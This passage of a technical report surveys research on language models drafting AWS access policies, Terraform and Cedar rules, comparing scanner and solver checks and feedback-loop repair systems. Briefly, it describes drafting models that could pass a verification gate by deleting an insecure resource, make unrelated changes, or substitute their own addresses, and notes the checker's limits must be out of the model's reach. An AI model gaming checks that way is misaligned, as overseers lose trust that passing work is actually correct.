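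Subnet access lists in AWS have the same problem. Suppose rule 100 blocks all traffic from `10.0.0.6`, a web server isolated after an attack. The administrator asks a drafting model to let the web servers use the database, and the model adds a rule that allows port 5432 from `10.0.0.0/24`. The isolated server can reach the database again if the new rule is number 90, but stays blocked if it is number 110. Both drafts fit the request, and a solver can show the difference but can't choose between them. Such overlaps are common; on a university campus network, 37.7% of the 11,088 access lists had rules that conflicted for some packet.

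Other systems differ in what their verifiers check. The system in *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (Lin, Zhou and Yu, 2025) checks a draft against a schema, which can reveal a missing field or an out-of-range value but not an unwanted path. The verifier in *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis* (2025) builds the network and tests connections between chosen endpoints. The system then turns each failure into an instruction for the next draft.

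*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models without such help on 231 faulty networks, which averaged 86 devices and 16,100 lines of configuration. Each model received a list of the broken properties and had to propose a repair, with no feedback on whether it worked. The best model, GPT-5.2, fully repaired 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything else. Models often found only some of the faults, or broke connections that had worked. Newer models have since replaced all the leading ones in the test, so the 25.5% figure is probably out of date.

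A verifier with the same list of properties would have rejected the other three quarters of GPT-5.2's repairs before deployment. The researchers created each fault by damaging a correct network, so Batfish could use the original to derive the properties that the repaired network should have, 12,700 on average. Few administrators have a correct original, and someone who asks for a new network has no correct version to compare it with.

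Models do better when they can try changes and see the results. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) let models configure small simulated networks, run diagnostic commands and correct their own mistakes without human help. DeepSeek-v4-pro did best with its extended reasoning mode off, completing 85.2% of 480 tasks, the highest score of any setting. With that mode on, it completed 73.8%, partly because it sometimes gave up after an error message. Some models replaced the addresses in the task with their own, producing sensible networks that didn't match the request.

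The 85.2% and the 25.5% aren't directly comparable, because the tasks, models, network sizes and standards of success all differ. Liu and colleagues judged the finished networks with hidden tests of specific behaviour, whereas Protogeros and colleagues compared forwarding across the whole network. If tests only check whether the web servers can connect, a configuration like the drafted database could pass them all and still be open to the internet.

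## How often do language models draft unsafe or wrong configurations?

Estimates range from about 6% to 100%, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers count as an error. Grok 3 failed to rebuild about 6% of a set of access policies from its own descriptions of them. In a test of Terraform code, every valid file from three commercial models broke at least one of a scanner's rules when the request didn't mention security. All the error rates below are for first drafts, before the model has seen any findings from a checker.

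### Valid code that isn't secure

Early benchmarks for infrastructure code, such as IaC-Eval (2024), measured whether a model's Terraform matched the request. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) tested whether valid code is also secure. They took 17 tasks on storage buckets, encryption keys or private networks from IaC-Eval's 458 and gave them to three commercial models and four smaller open ones.

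Each task came in three versions. The *plain* version gave only the task. The *basic* version added general advice, such as encrypting data and blocking public access. The *detailed* version listed the scanner rules the code had to satisfy and the settings they required. Each model wrote 510 files, counting repeats.

The researchers then ran two pattern scanners on every file that Terraform accepted as valid. Checkov flags departures from good practice in areas such as encryption, access control and logging. Trivy rates problems by severity, and the researchers counted only those rated medium or worse. A file failed if it had even one such finding. The table leaves out the two models that wrote the fewest valid files.

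| Model | Valid files, all versions | Passed Checkov, detailed version | Passed Trivy, detailed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 77.8% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.8% | 0% | 7.3% |

Validity is clearly a poor guide to security. WizardCoder wrote valid code almost as often as Gemini, but none of it passed Checkov.

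The wording of the request made a large difference to the commercial models. Four of Claude's files passed Trivy with the plain version, compared with 102 with the basic version. This suggests that Claude could already write many of the protections but left them out unless the request asked for them. GPT-5.4's passes fell from 51 with the basic version to 24 with the detailed one. The longer instructions led it to write more elaborate settings, such as encrypted logs, with references between resources that Trivy couldn't resolve.

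The Checkov results don't measure how often a draft exposes data. The three rules that the files broke most often require a bucket to send event notifications, a bucket to keep a copy in another region, and a network to log its traffic. A bucket with no second copy fails Checkov even if it is private. None of the 17 tasks was mainly about IAM policies, which Vargas and colleagues leave to future work.

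The security figures also exclude invalid files. Many of these came from complex tasks involving encryption and logging, so some of the drafts where security matters most have no security result.

A solver would also have been unable to check some valid files. AWS's validator for Terraform reads a plan, and Terraform could produce a plan for only 363 of Claude's 510 files, 318 of GPT-5.4's and 303 of Gemini's. Across all seven models, most failures to produce a plan occurred because the code declared a variable without giving it a value. The validator has no policy to check until a user supplies that value.

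### Comparing models with people

People also write infrastructure code that scanners flag, so a model's failure rate is hard to interpret by itself. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the same three scanners (Checkov, Trivy and KICS) on code from models and from people. Nine models, some in more than one reasoning mode, wrote 1,196 files for 100 tasks. The human-written code consisted of 634 templates from three public repositories.

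Ranking the models by raw counts of findings would have been misleading. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most high- or critical-severity findings (573), largely because it wrote so much code. Phi-3, a small open model, had none because it wrote almost nothing that the scanners could read, yet it ranked worst per resource.

Dividing findings by the number of resources doesn't make files of different lengths comparable, because short files have more findings per resource than long ones. Among human-written files, those with one resource average 4.51 findings per resource, and those with 20 or more average 1.10. Ignoring length could therefore make shorter files look more carelessly written, so Shaw compared files with similar numbers of resources.

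| Resources in the file | Findings per resource, models relative to people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3–5 | 2.3 times |
| 6–10 | 1.8 times |
| 11–20 | 2.3 times |
| 20+ | 1.4 times (not statistically significant) |

Overall, every model's drafts had 3.21 to 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human templates. Shaw concludes that switching to another model would not help much, and that reviewers should worry more about short drafts, which tend to get the least attention.

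The comparison behind the 3.5-fold gap has several weaknesses. Of the 100 tasks, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a machine with an open SSH port, and a model that did as asked got a finding for it. The first version of the paper wrongly described the tasks as neutral, and Shaw corrected this after Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, audited the data. Without those 52 tasks, the models still had 2.40 to 3.87 times as many findings as people.

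The best evidence of what a model does by default would come from tasks that ask for neither secure nor insecure settings, but there were too few of them. Shaw counted 15 and got a ratio of 4.01, while Chauhan, using different sorting rules, counted 10 and got 2.50. The human templates also weren't written for the same tasks, and many are teaching examples that may be deliberately short.

The study's method of counting resources is also a problem. It found an average of only 0.90 resources in the models' CloudFormation files and 1.15 in their files for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Shaw warns that these counts are too low, which inflates the findings per resource. An undercount could also put a long file in the one-resource group, so the 4.9 in the table may be too high.

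The counts for Terraform are more reliable. The models' files had 4.60 findings per resource, compared with 2.75 for the human-written files. The models' files were about ten times as long on average, which should have lowered their rate, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Shaw also tested whether reasoning helps. Claude Opus 4.6 had 13.2% fewer findings per resource on simple tasks with its extended thinking mode on. Telling it to think step by step made no clear difference. Even in thinking mode, the model used a median of only 29 tokens (short pieces of text) to reason about a simple task, so the result is weak evidence of what longer reasoning could achieve.

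A scanner's rules reflect only one view of what counts as insecure. Shaw asked three cloud security practitioners whether each task in a sample involved a meaningful security decision, and their answers matched barely more often than they would have by chance.

### Recognising insecure code

A model that recognises a weakness could warn the user about it. *GENSIAC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models recognise weaknesses in scripts for Ansible, Chef and Puppet, three tools that install and configure software on machines. The test covered nine kinds of weakness, including passwords written into the code and services open to every network address. Models had to report weaknesses both while writing a script from instructions and while inspecting an existing one.

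The researchers scored each model by its F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of its warnings that were right) with *recall* (the share of the weaknesses that it found):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models. When it inspected scripts, about a third of its warnings were wrong (precision 0.673) and it missed almost half the weaknesses (recall 0.529), for an F1 score of 0.592. It scored 0.549 when writing scripts. These results depend on a prompt that told the models to report weaknesses. When the prompt only asked for a script, they rarely gave a warning.

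Li and colleagues then fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, on 22,000 examples. Its score rose from 0.276 to 0.771 for writing and from 0.303 to 0.858 for inspection, both well above GPT-4's. The training needed less than 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a small team could do it.

But the improvement partly reflects how the researchers chose the labels. GLITCH, a pattern scanner, labelled the training examples and flagged the weaknesses used in the test, and the researchers removed its false alarms from the test by hand. CodeLlama therefore learned to flag the same kinds of weakness as GLITCH. Some of its largest gains were on conventions, such as comments that mention unfinished work. When writing scripts, it was still worse than GPT-4 at detecting a service open to every address, the weakness closest to the network errors in the previous section.

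The skills also transferred unevenly between languages. Training CodeLlama on only Chef and Puppet raised its score for writing Ansible scripts from 0.371 to just 0.417. Even a model with a perfect score on this test could still write unsafe drafts, because the test only measures whether it can spot nine kinds of weakness.

### Comparing a draft with the intended policy

Two studies used a solver to measure errors in access policies written by language models. The researchers started with an existing policy, had a model write a new one from a description of the original, and checked whether the two allowed the same requests.

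Vatsa and colleagues used 47 policies, most of them from AWS user forums. A software engineer described each in ordinary English, for example that Alice's requests to read objects in the public bucket should be allowed. GPT-4's drafts from these descriptions were mostly incomparable with the originals, as mentioned earlier, but they came closer when the engineer used a structured notation:

```
ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/
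```

The improvement suggests that many of the errors came from the descriptions. If a description is loose, a draft can match it and still differ from the original policy, which the study counts as the model's error. The study also tested only one model.

In another test, GPT-4 received 100 lists of requests to allow or deny and wrote a policy for each. On average, its policies gave the right answer for 83.82% of the requests on the list. A policy could score that high without denying anything, because the lists contained 30 to 150 requests to allow and only 5 to 20 to deny. On a list with 90 to allow and 12 to deny, for example, a policy that allowed every request would score 88%.

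The other study, *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, first appeared in October 2025 as *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*. The researchers had a model, rather than a person, explain each of 587 AWS policies in English. In a new conversation, the model then wrote a policy from that explanation alone.

The best model without a reasoning mode rebuilt 45.8% of the policies exactly. Most reasoning models scored at least 86.4%, and Grok 3 did best with 93.7%. Claude was the exception and appears to have had the lowest score, 36.0%. Yet its explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were very similar, so a consistent explanation is weak evidence that a policy is right.

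The researchers also gave each model a policy and 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed, and asked for the outcome of each. The reasoning models got between 59.1% and 67.9% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Some of the same models could rebuild the policies accurately, so a model may be able to reproduce the structure of a policy without working out its effect on a particular request.

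The researchers argue that using the model's own explanation removes any ambiguity, so a failed reconstruction must be the model's fault. The model is at fault either way, but it may have left something out of the explanation and then drafted correctly from it. The test is also easier than real work in one respect, because an administrator's request is seldom as complete as a description of a finished policy. In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 4 had to write an equivalent of each of 41 policies from user forums, and it got five wrong.

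### How far apart are two policies?

A solver's verdict that two policies differ doesn't show whether they disagree on one request or on millions. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, in *Quacky*, describe a tool that measures the difference. Quacky translates each policy into a formula, as Zelkova does, but then counts the requests that satisfy it. If D is the draft and R is the intended policy, it can count two kinds of error:

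```
excess access:   number of requests that satisfy D ∧ ¬R
missing access:  number of requests that satisfy R ∧ ¬D
```

Suppose the `example-reports` bucket holds ten files, two of them in the `payroll` folder. Five parties (`report-builder`, the intern and three strangers) might each try to read any file, which makes 50 possible requests. The administrator wants `report-builder` to read all ten files and the intern to read the eight outside `payroll`, so the intended policy allows 18 requests. The table compares this policy with three drafts. *Similarity* is the number of requests that both policies allow, divided by the number that at least one allows.

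| Draft | Allowed | Excess | Missing | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody reads all files except payroll | 40 | 24 | 2 | 16/42 = 0.38 |
| The same, with payroll closed only to the intern | 48 | 30 | 0 | 18/48 = 0.38 |
| `report-builder` and the intern read everything | 20 | 2 | 0 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

The top row is the payroll draft from the start of this report, and the second row is the obvious but bad repair. The repair restores the two missing requests, so a solver would no longer report missing access. But it also opens the payroll files to three strangers, which adds six excess requests.

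The last draft has a high similarity score and only two excess requests, but those two let the intern read the payroll. A count weights every request equally, so it doesn't show how serious an error is.

Another complication in real policies is that a pattern such as `example-*` matches infinitely many names. In the explanation test, researchers therefore counted only strings of up to 100 characters, drawn from 95 printable ones. Under these limits, `example-*` leaves eight more characters free than `example-reports/*`, so it matches about 6.6 quadrillion (95⁸) times as many names. Almost none of those names belong to a real file, so the counts are useful for ranking similar drafts but don't measure how much data is exposed.

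Counting can also help people review a draft. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* presents PolicySummarizer, which computes an exact pattern for the resources on which two policies differ. A language model then writes a simpler pattern, and the tool counts matching strings to measure how similar the two patterns are. If they aren't similar enough, the user gets the exact one. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. People reviewing drafts without such help are therefore likely to miss many of these errors.

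### Scanners and solvers measure different errors

A scanner counts violations of a fixed list of rules, while the solver in these studies checks a draft against one particular intention. A draft can therefore pass either check and fail the other.

| Draft | Scanner | Solver, given the intended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Private bucket with no copy in another region | fault | no fault |
| Public bucket for a website, as the owner asked | fault | no fault |
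| Bucket policy that also lets the intern read the payroll | no fault | fault |

These error rates therefore can't be compared directly. A 77% failure rate under Checkov and a 6% failure rate in the explanation test don't show that models are better at access policies than at Terraform. The failure rate a scanner reports can rise when someone adds a rule, even if the drafts stay the same. In Shaw's study, Checkov reported 14,017 findings and Trivy reported 10,753 on the same set of files.

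The solver's rate depends just as much on how drafts are compared with the intention. If the check requires exact equivalence, a draft fails even if it differs only on requests that nobody would ever make. If the check only sets an upper limit on what a draft may allow, many more drafts would pass. A solver would also accept a dangerous draft if the intention was dangerous, as with the tasks that asked for an open SSH port. A fair comparison would require applying both methods to the same drafts and checking them against a written intention, and none of these studies did that.

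The researchers who ran the explanation test see a problem with requiring a written intention, which they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. If an administrator can state exactly what a policy should allow, an ordinary program can write the policy and no language model is needed. If the statement is vague, there is nothing definite to check the draft against. This is a good argument against expecting a proof that a whole policy is right, but a weaker one against partial checks, because a rule such as "no stranger can read this bucket" is exact without describing the whole policy. The model can fill in the rest, and the solver can still reject any draft that breaks the rule.

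The error rates in these studies are probably higher than those of current models, because newer models have replaced all the leading ones tested. GPT-4 and the other models in Li and colleagues' test date from 2023. Reasoning alone made a large difference in the explanation test. Researchers have also moved on to systems that check the policies they write, such as *AutoCedar* (2026) and *Reparo* (2026).

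Better models should make fewer mistakes with syntax and logic, but some errors come from the request. If an administrator asks only for Alice to have read access to a bucket, even a perfect model can't tell from those words whether an intern who already has access should keep it.

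## Do drafts improve when a solver's findings go back to the model?

Drafts usually improve when the model can revise them using a solver's findings. In a test of *AutoCedar* on 100 policy-writing tasks, GPT-5.5 met the target on 84 tasks with one attempt, and on all 100 when it could revise its drafts this way. But the findings only help a draft meet the target the solver was given, which may be wrong. In another test of *AutoCedar*, 19 of the 22 failures came from a wrong target.

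### How the loop works

The drafting model writes a policy, and a solver checks it against an upper and a lower limit. If a check fails, a program sends the finding back to the model, which writes another draft. The finding may be a counterexample or the position of the faulty statement. The loop ends when every check passes or the model runs out of attempts.

The payroll draft should let only `report-builder` read the payroll files. The administrator specified all access exactly, so the upper and lower limits are the same. Suppose the program sends back one finding at a time.

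| Draft | Allow statement | Deny statement | Solver's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everybody, all files | everybody, `payroll` | too strict: `report-builder` can't read `payroll/march.csv` |
| 2 | everybody, all files | intern, `payroll` | too loose: a stranger can read `payroll/march.csv` |
| 3 | the two roles, all files | intern, `payroll` | none |

Draft 2 is the bad repair from earlier, which fixes the request in the first finding but makes the policy worse. After the second finding, the model names the two roles:

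```json
"Statement": [
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Principal": {"AWS": [
      "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/report-builder",
      "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/intern"
    ]},
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
  },
  {
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/intern"},
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/payroll/*"
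  }
]
```

Nobody has to trust the model for the final verdict, because the solver reads only the draft and the limits, and the model must not be able to edit the limits.

The loop can still fail to finish. A counterexample is a single request, and the model may fix only that request. For example, it could block strangers from `payroll/march.csv` alone, and the solver would then find that they can still access `payroll/april.csv`. Older synthesis programs that learn from counterexamples can rule out each past failure for good. *AutoCedar* points out that a language model has no such mechanism and can bring back an old mistake in its next draft.

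The upper and lower limits may also contradict each other, so that no policy satisfies both. A solver can detect this before the first draft by checking that the upper limit allows everything the lower limit requires.

### Repairing a policy from a list of requests

Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025), in *CloudFix*, used the loop to repair faulty AWS policies. The user supplies the policy, a list of requests it must allow and a list it must deny. CloudFix translates them into formulas with Quacky, the counting tool described earlier, and the solver Z3 finds the requests that get the wrong result. CloudFix then looks for the statement responsible:

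- If the policy wrongly allows a request, CloudFix tests each Allow statement by itself. Any statement that allows the request is at fault.
- If the policy wrongly denies a request, CloudFix combines each Deny statement with a policy that allows everything. If the combination still denies the request, that Deny statement is at fault.
- If no Deny statement is at fault, the denial is implicit and the policy lacks an Allow statement.

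In the payroll draft, CloudFix would identify the Deny statement as the cause of `report-builder`'s missing access and the Allow statement as the cause of the stranger's access to `q3.pdf`. The model receives these findings with the policy and the lists, and has up to five attempts to repair the policy.

The researchers collected 282 faulty policies from AWS re:Post, a user forum, and generated the requests with a program. The policies were short, averaging 1.58 statements. The main tests used CodeLlama-7B, a small open model from 2023. For comparison, the same model also tried to repair the policies without being told which statements were at fault. The table shows how many policies handled every listed request correctly after repair.

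| Requests listed | Repaired without fault location | Repaired with fault location |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 136 (48.2%) | 237 (84.0%) |
| 20 | 149 (52.8%) | 170 (60.3%) |
| 30 | 63 (22.3%) | 153 (54.3%) |
| 50 | 0 (0%) | 7 (2.5%) |

Telling the model which statement was faulty clearly helped with up to 30 requests. With 50, the difference in average accuracy was not statistically significant. Both columns come from a loop that includes a solver, so the table measures the value of locating the fault, not of feedback in general.

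The collapse at 50 requests was probably due more to the model than to the method. CodeLlama dropped conditions on network addresses, replaced real principals with made-up ones, and sometimes repeated invalid JSON until it ran out of space. Three other small models did worse, fully repairing between 7% and 14% of the policies with 30 requests. A current model should avoid many of these mistakes.

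The specification is a more lasting weakness. CloudFix's solver could cover every possible request, but CloudFix uses it to check only the requests on the lists. A "complete repair" therefore means that the policy passed those tests, not that the whole policy was proven correct. If the lists include no request from a stranger, CloudFix could accept draft 2 above.

Hall and colleagues partly tested for this by trying each repaired policy on 15 unseen requests. The policies handled 84.9% of them correctly, compared with 79.9% without fault location. But the unseen requests were close variants of listed ones, such as reading the next file in the same folder, so the test is weak evidence about access elsewhere. Comparing the repaired policy with an upper limit would check that access too.

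Writing the lists also takes work. For ten of the policies, GPT-5 wrote the requests from the forum user's description, but it was also given the corrected policy, which a real user wouldn't have. Accuracy on those requests rose from 46.7% to 86.4% after repair.

If no attempt succeeds, CloudFix returns the best policy it has found. That policy has failed its check, so an automated deployment must not treat it as a finished repair.

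### Cedar, a language built for analysis

Cedar is an open-source AWS language for access policies. Whereas IAM controls access to AWS resources, Cedar usually controls what people can do inside an application, such as downloading a song. The rules below are for a musician who shares an album, an example from *AutoCedar*:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { resource.album.band.members.contains(principal) };

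permit (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { principal.isProducer };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
when { resource.underEmbargo };
```

Band members and producers can download tracks, but nobody can download a track under embargo. Cedar combines its rules as IAM does, with `permit` and `forbid` in place of Allow and Deny. An application can also have a *schema*, which lists its user and resource types, their attributes and the possible actions. A validator uses the schema to catch mistakes such as misspelled attributes.

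Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* how the designers kept the language simple enough for solvers. Policies have no general loops and can't change data. The translation to formulas is sound. It is also *complete*, so every counterexample is real, and *decidable*, so a solver can in principle always reach an answer. Zelkova isn't guaranteed to reach an answer for IAM and sometimes returns "unknown".

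In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, but never in a circle. Without a rule against circles, the solver could return an impossible counterexample in which teams A and B belong to each other. Applying the rule to every possible team would prevent this but could make the solver run out of time. Cedar's compiler therefore applies it only to the users, teams and resources that the policy refers to. This is enough because the policy's result can't depend on any others.

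Suppose a to-do list application has one rule that lets everyone create lists and view their own, and another that stops interns from creating lists. A developer merges the two rules to tidy the policy, but the merged rule excludes interns from both actions. The solver finds that an intern called Aaron can no longer view his own lists. Translating and solving such questions took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the example applications that Cutler and colleagues tested.

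The translation could contain errors. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) warns that small mistakes can silently break the guarantees and are hard to catch by testing. The paper presents a version of the compiler with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The program that makes the access decisions is written in Rust. AWS compares it with a Lean model on random inputs, which had revealed nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. As with IAM, the evidence that the model matches the running program comes from testing.

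### Agreeing on a target before drafting

AutoCedar divides the work into two stages. In the first, a model turns written requirements into a target. It proposes a schema if the application has none, then translates each requirement into a short Cedar condition. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each piece. A program then combines the approved conditions into lower and upper limits, called *floors* and *ceilings*. For downloads in the album example, they are:

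```
floor 1:  (user is in the album's band) ∧ ¬(track is under embargo)
floor 2:  (user is a producer) ∧ ¬(track is under embargo)
ceiling:  floor 1 ∨ floor 2
```

In the second stage, the model writes a policy from the schema and a plain-English summary of the target. A solver checks that the policy allows everything in each floor and nothing outside the ceiling, and that no rule can cause an error. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, so a faulty `forbid` could let through the access it was meant to block.

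If the policy breaks a limit, AutoCedar sends the model an instruction to tighten or loosen it, with a counterexample if there is one. To demonstrate this, the researchers deleted the embargo rule by hand. The solver found that a producer could download a track under embargo, and AutoCedar generated an instruction to tighten the policy. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar by default returns no policy, which is safer than returning the best one so far.

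The clearest evidence that feedback improves drafts comes from the 100-task test, which kept the model, tasks and targets the same and changed only the information given to the model.

| What GPT-5.5 received | Tasks passed | Average failed checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 | $1.42 |
| The same plus the target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 | $1.62 |
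| Ordinary error messages and solver findings, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 | $5.73 |
| Findings with a direction of repair, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 | $5.83 |

Showing the model the target brought the failed drafts much closer to passing but didn't increase the number that passed. Feedback did increase that number, at about four times the cost, though the total was still less than six cents per task. The last improvement, from 94 to 100, comes from only six tasks.

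Each of these tasks came with a ready-made target. In a harder test of 200 cases, AutoCedar had to work out the target from a written requirement. A solver then checked whether its policy allowed exactly the same requests as a correct "gold" policy. AutoCedar, using GPT-6-Luna, matched the gold policy in 178 cases. The same model matched it in 132 when it wrote the policy directly.

Three of AutoCedar's 22 failures were runs that didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy passed every check, but at least one check was wrong. In 16 of these, a floor required access that the gold policy denies, so the solver would have rejected the correct policy as too strict. In two, a ceiling forbade access that the gold policy allows, and one had both faults.

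The album example shows how such an error can arise. One requirement says that "the producer" may download any track, and the model turned this into `principal.isProducer`. That condition is true for anyone who produces albums, including people who didn't work on this one. If the musician meant only her own producer, the policy lets other producers download her tracks, even though it passed all seven checks.

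The gain from 132 to 178 is also weaker evidence for the value of feedback on the final draft than it seems. *AutoCedar* acknowledges that joining the floors produces a policy that meets any target the tool calculates, and an ordinary program could do that. The gain therefore probably comes from the first stage, where the model translates one requirement at a time and the tool checks each piece. The model's final draft matters more for targets written by hand, which may require the policy to allow at least one request of some kind without specifying which.

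The second test used requirements for three existing systems, from which the researchers derived 316 requests with known outcomes. A request counted as correct only if the generated schema could express it and the policy then gave the right result.

| Requirements | Requests | Correct, direct generation | Correct, AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course registration | 67 | 42 | 58 |
| Conference management | 41 | 16 | 31 |
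| Health records | 208 | 51 | 179 |
| Total | 316 | 109 | 268 |

AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies got two of those wrong. Direct generation could express 253 and got 144 of those wrong, nearly all in the health records system. Its schema there used generic actions that could express many requests but couldn't distinguish those to allow from those to deny. These totals come from only three sets of requirements, and the health records system accounts for most of the gap in errors. The researchers haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers.

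*Reparo* generates policies from an application's code, comments and documentation, without a reviewed target to check them against, and repairs them using error messages from the policy language's validator. At least 99% of the policies were valid after repair. But when a different model wrote test requests from the same material, the Cedar policies gave the expected result for only 82.0% to 86.5% of them. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some of the tests were wrong and both models could misread the same comment.

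### Repairs that satisfy a scanner

Most settings in infrastructure code have no equivalent of Zelkova, so researchers often put a scanner in the loop. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, the researcher who audited Shaw's data, tested this on 50 Terraform and 20 Kubernetes files. Each file broke a rule of the scanner Checkov. A repair had to pass three gates:

1. Checkov can read the repaired file.
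2. The file no longer breaks the rule in question.
3. The file doesn't break any rule that the original file satisfied.

The tool also recorded the size of each change, but a large change didn't count as a failure. Three models each tried to repair every file in three ways, for a total of 630 runs. The *plain* prompt only asked for a repair. The *structured* prompt named the rule and the affected resource. The *loop* started with the structured prompt and allowed two more attempts using Checkov's findings as feedback. The table shows the share of Terraform files that passed all three gates.

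| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

In one case, a file created a machine with an unencrypted disk. Sonnet removed the machine's public address instead of encrypting the disk, a sensible but unrelated change. The second gate caught this, and Sonnet encrypted the disk on its next attempt.

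The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because both begin with the same prompt. But part of the gain may come from a weakness in that prompt, which pointed to one resource although the second gate required the whole file to comply with the rule. Chauhan suggests that the models fixed the named resource and missed others with the same fault. If so, the models mainly learned from the first round of feedback what the gate required. For Opus, 17 files passed on the first attempt, 28 more on the second and only one more on the third.

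The gates are much weaker than a proof. Checkov checks only its own rules, and the gates set no minimum for what a repaired file must keep. A model could therefore pass by deleting the insecure resource, just as an empty policy passes a check for excess access. The third gate also compares only the names of broken rules. If one bucket in the original file lacked encryption, a repair could remove encryption from a second bucket and still pass.

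Feedback from an attempted deployment can reveal other errors. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs Terraform in a test environment and returns the errors to the model. GPT-5 scored 54.90 on IaC-Eval when it had only relevant examples to work from, and 74.02 with the full system. Without the deployment feedback, the system scored 56.93. IaC-Eval doesn't measure whether the configurations are secure.

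### Removing access without a language model

For one common repair, removing access that nobody uses, AWS researchers found a method that needs no language model. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, describe IAM-PolicyRefiner, which narrows a policy to fit a log of past requests. In their example, an instructor doesn't yet know which folders her teaching assistants will need. She therefore allows `s3:Put*` on everything in `plclass/*`. During a trial run, the log records two uploads:

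```
s3:PutObject   plclass/fall/grade/h1/luke.doc
s3:PutObject   plclass/fall/grade/t1/jane.doc
```

The tool replaces each wildcard with the longest prefix that the logged values share, and keeps a `*` for the rest. The statement becomes `s3:PutObject` on `plclass/fall/grade/*`, so the assistants can upload graded work but can't overwrite the students' submissions. The tool narrows ranges of network addresses similarly, keeping the leading bits that all the logged addresses share.

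The new policy allows every logged request and nothing that the old one refused. If the statements don't overlap and the patterns are unambiguous, it is also the tightest policy that keeps the original's structure. The researchers tried the tool on 11 roles with three months of logs each. It removed 76% of the permitted actions on average and took less than six seconds per role on a machine with 96 virtual processors. They used Access Analyzer's policy checks to confirm that every new policy was less permissive than the old one.

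The result depends on how much activity the log covers. When the tool used only the first half of each log, its policies allowed every request in the second half. When it used only the first tenth, one role's policy would have blocked 38% of the requests in the full log. A job that runs once a year could lose access even if the log covers three months.

A correct method can also give a useless answer. Another version of the tool starts from permissions that nobody has used and adds a Deny statement to block them. For all six roles in the test, it first denied everything, because the names of unused actions from different services had no common prefix. When the researchers let it list several actions separately, it removed an average of 57% of the permitted actions.

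Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) also tighten policy rules using an access log. Neither method can write a policy for a new application, which has no log, or add access that a policy lacks. IAM-PolicyRefiner couldn't repair the payroll draft, for example, because `report-builder` needs more access than the draft gives it. If a stranger had read `q3.pdf` during the logging period, the tool would preserve that access, because it treats every logged request as non-malicious.

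### What the model adds and what it costs

A language model can work from a sentence such as "band members may download any track", and it can both add and remove access. But the process is slower and less predictable, and it may not finish. The published figures come from different tasks and machines, so they give only a rough idea of how large these drawbacks are.

| System | Time | Cost of the model |
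|---|---|---|
| CloudFix, 10 to 50 requests | 2 to 22 minutes per policy | not reported (model run locally) |
| AutoCedar, with a ready-made target | 9 to 25 seconds per policy | 2 to 4 cents |
| IaC-Guard-V, loop | 5 to 18 seconds per file | 0.2 to 5 cents per successful repair |
| IAM-PolicyRefiner, 96 virtual processors | 1 to 6 seconds per role | none |

In CloudFix, the solver took less than 1% of the total time when the model was given the statements at fault. Checking every draft therefore adds little time, and most time savings would have to come from better first drafts. *RAISE* (2026) aims to improve those drafts by using formal verification findings to train the drafting model, instead of only to repair one policy at a time.

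The table leaves out the larger burden, which is the reviewer's time. Someone must approve AutoCedar's conditions or write CloudFix's lists, and a mistake there can pass every later check. If an existing policy is merely too broad and has a long, trustworthy log, IAM-PolicyRefiner avoids most of that work. For a new application, a person or a model must write the first policy, which a team could narrow using the log a few months later.

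## How do commercial services combine a drafting model with a solver?

AWS sells two services in which a language model drafts rules and a solver checks them before they take effect. Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore (AgentCore Policy) has been generally available since March 2026, and AWS Greenlight has been in preview since 1 December 2026. Both write rules for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a payment system or a customer database. The solver can find rules that contradict each other, or a rule that allows everything. It can't check whether the rules match what the company wanted unless someone states separately what that was.

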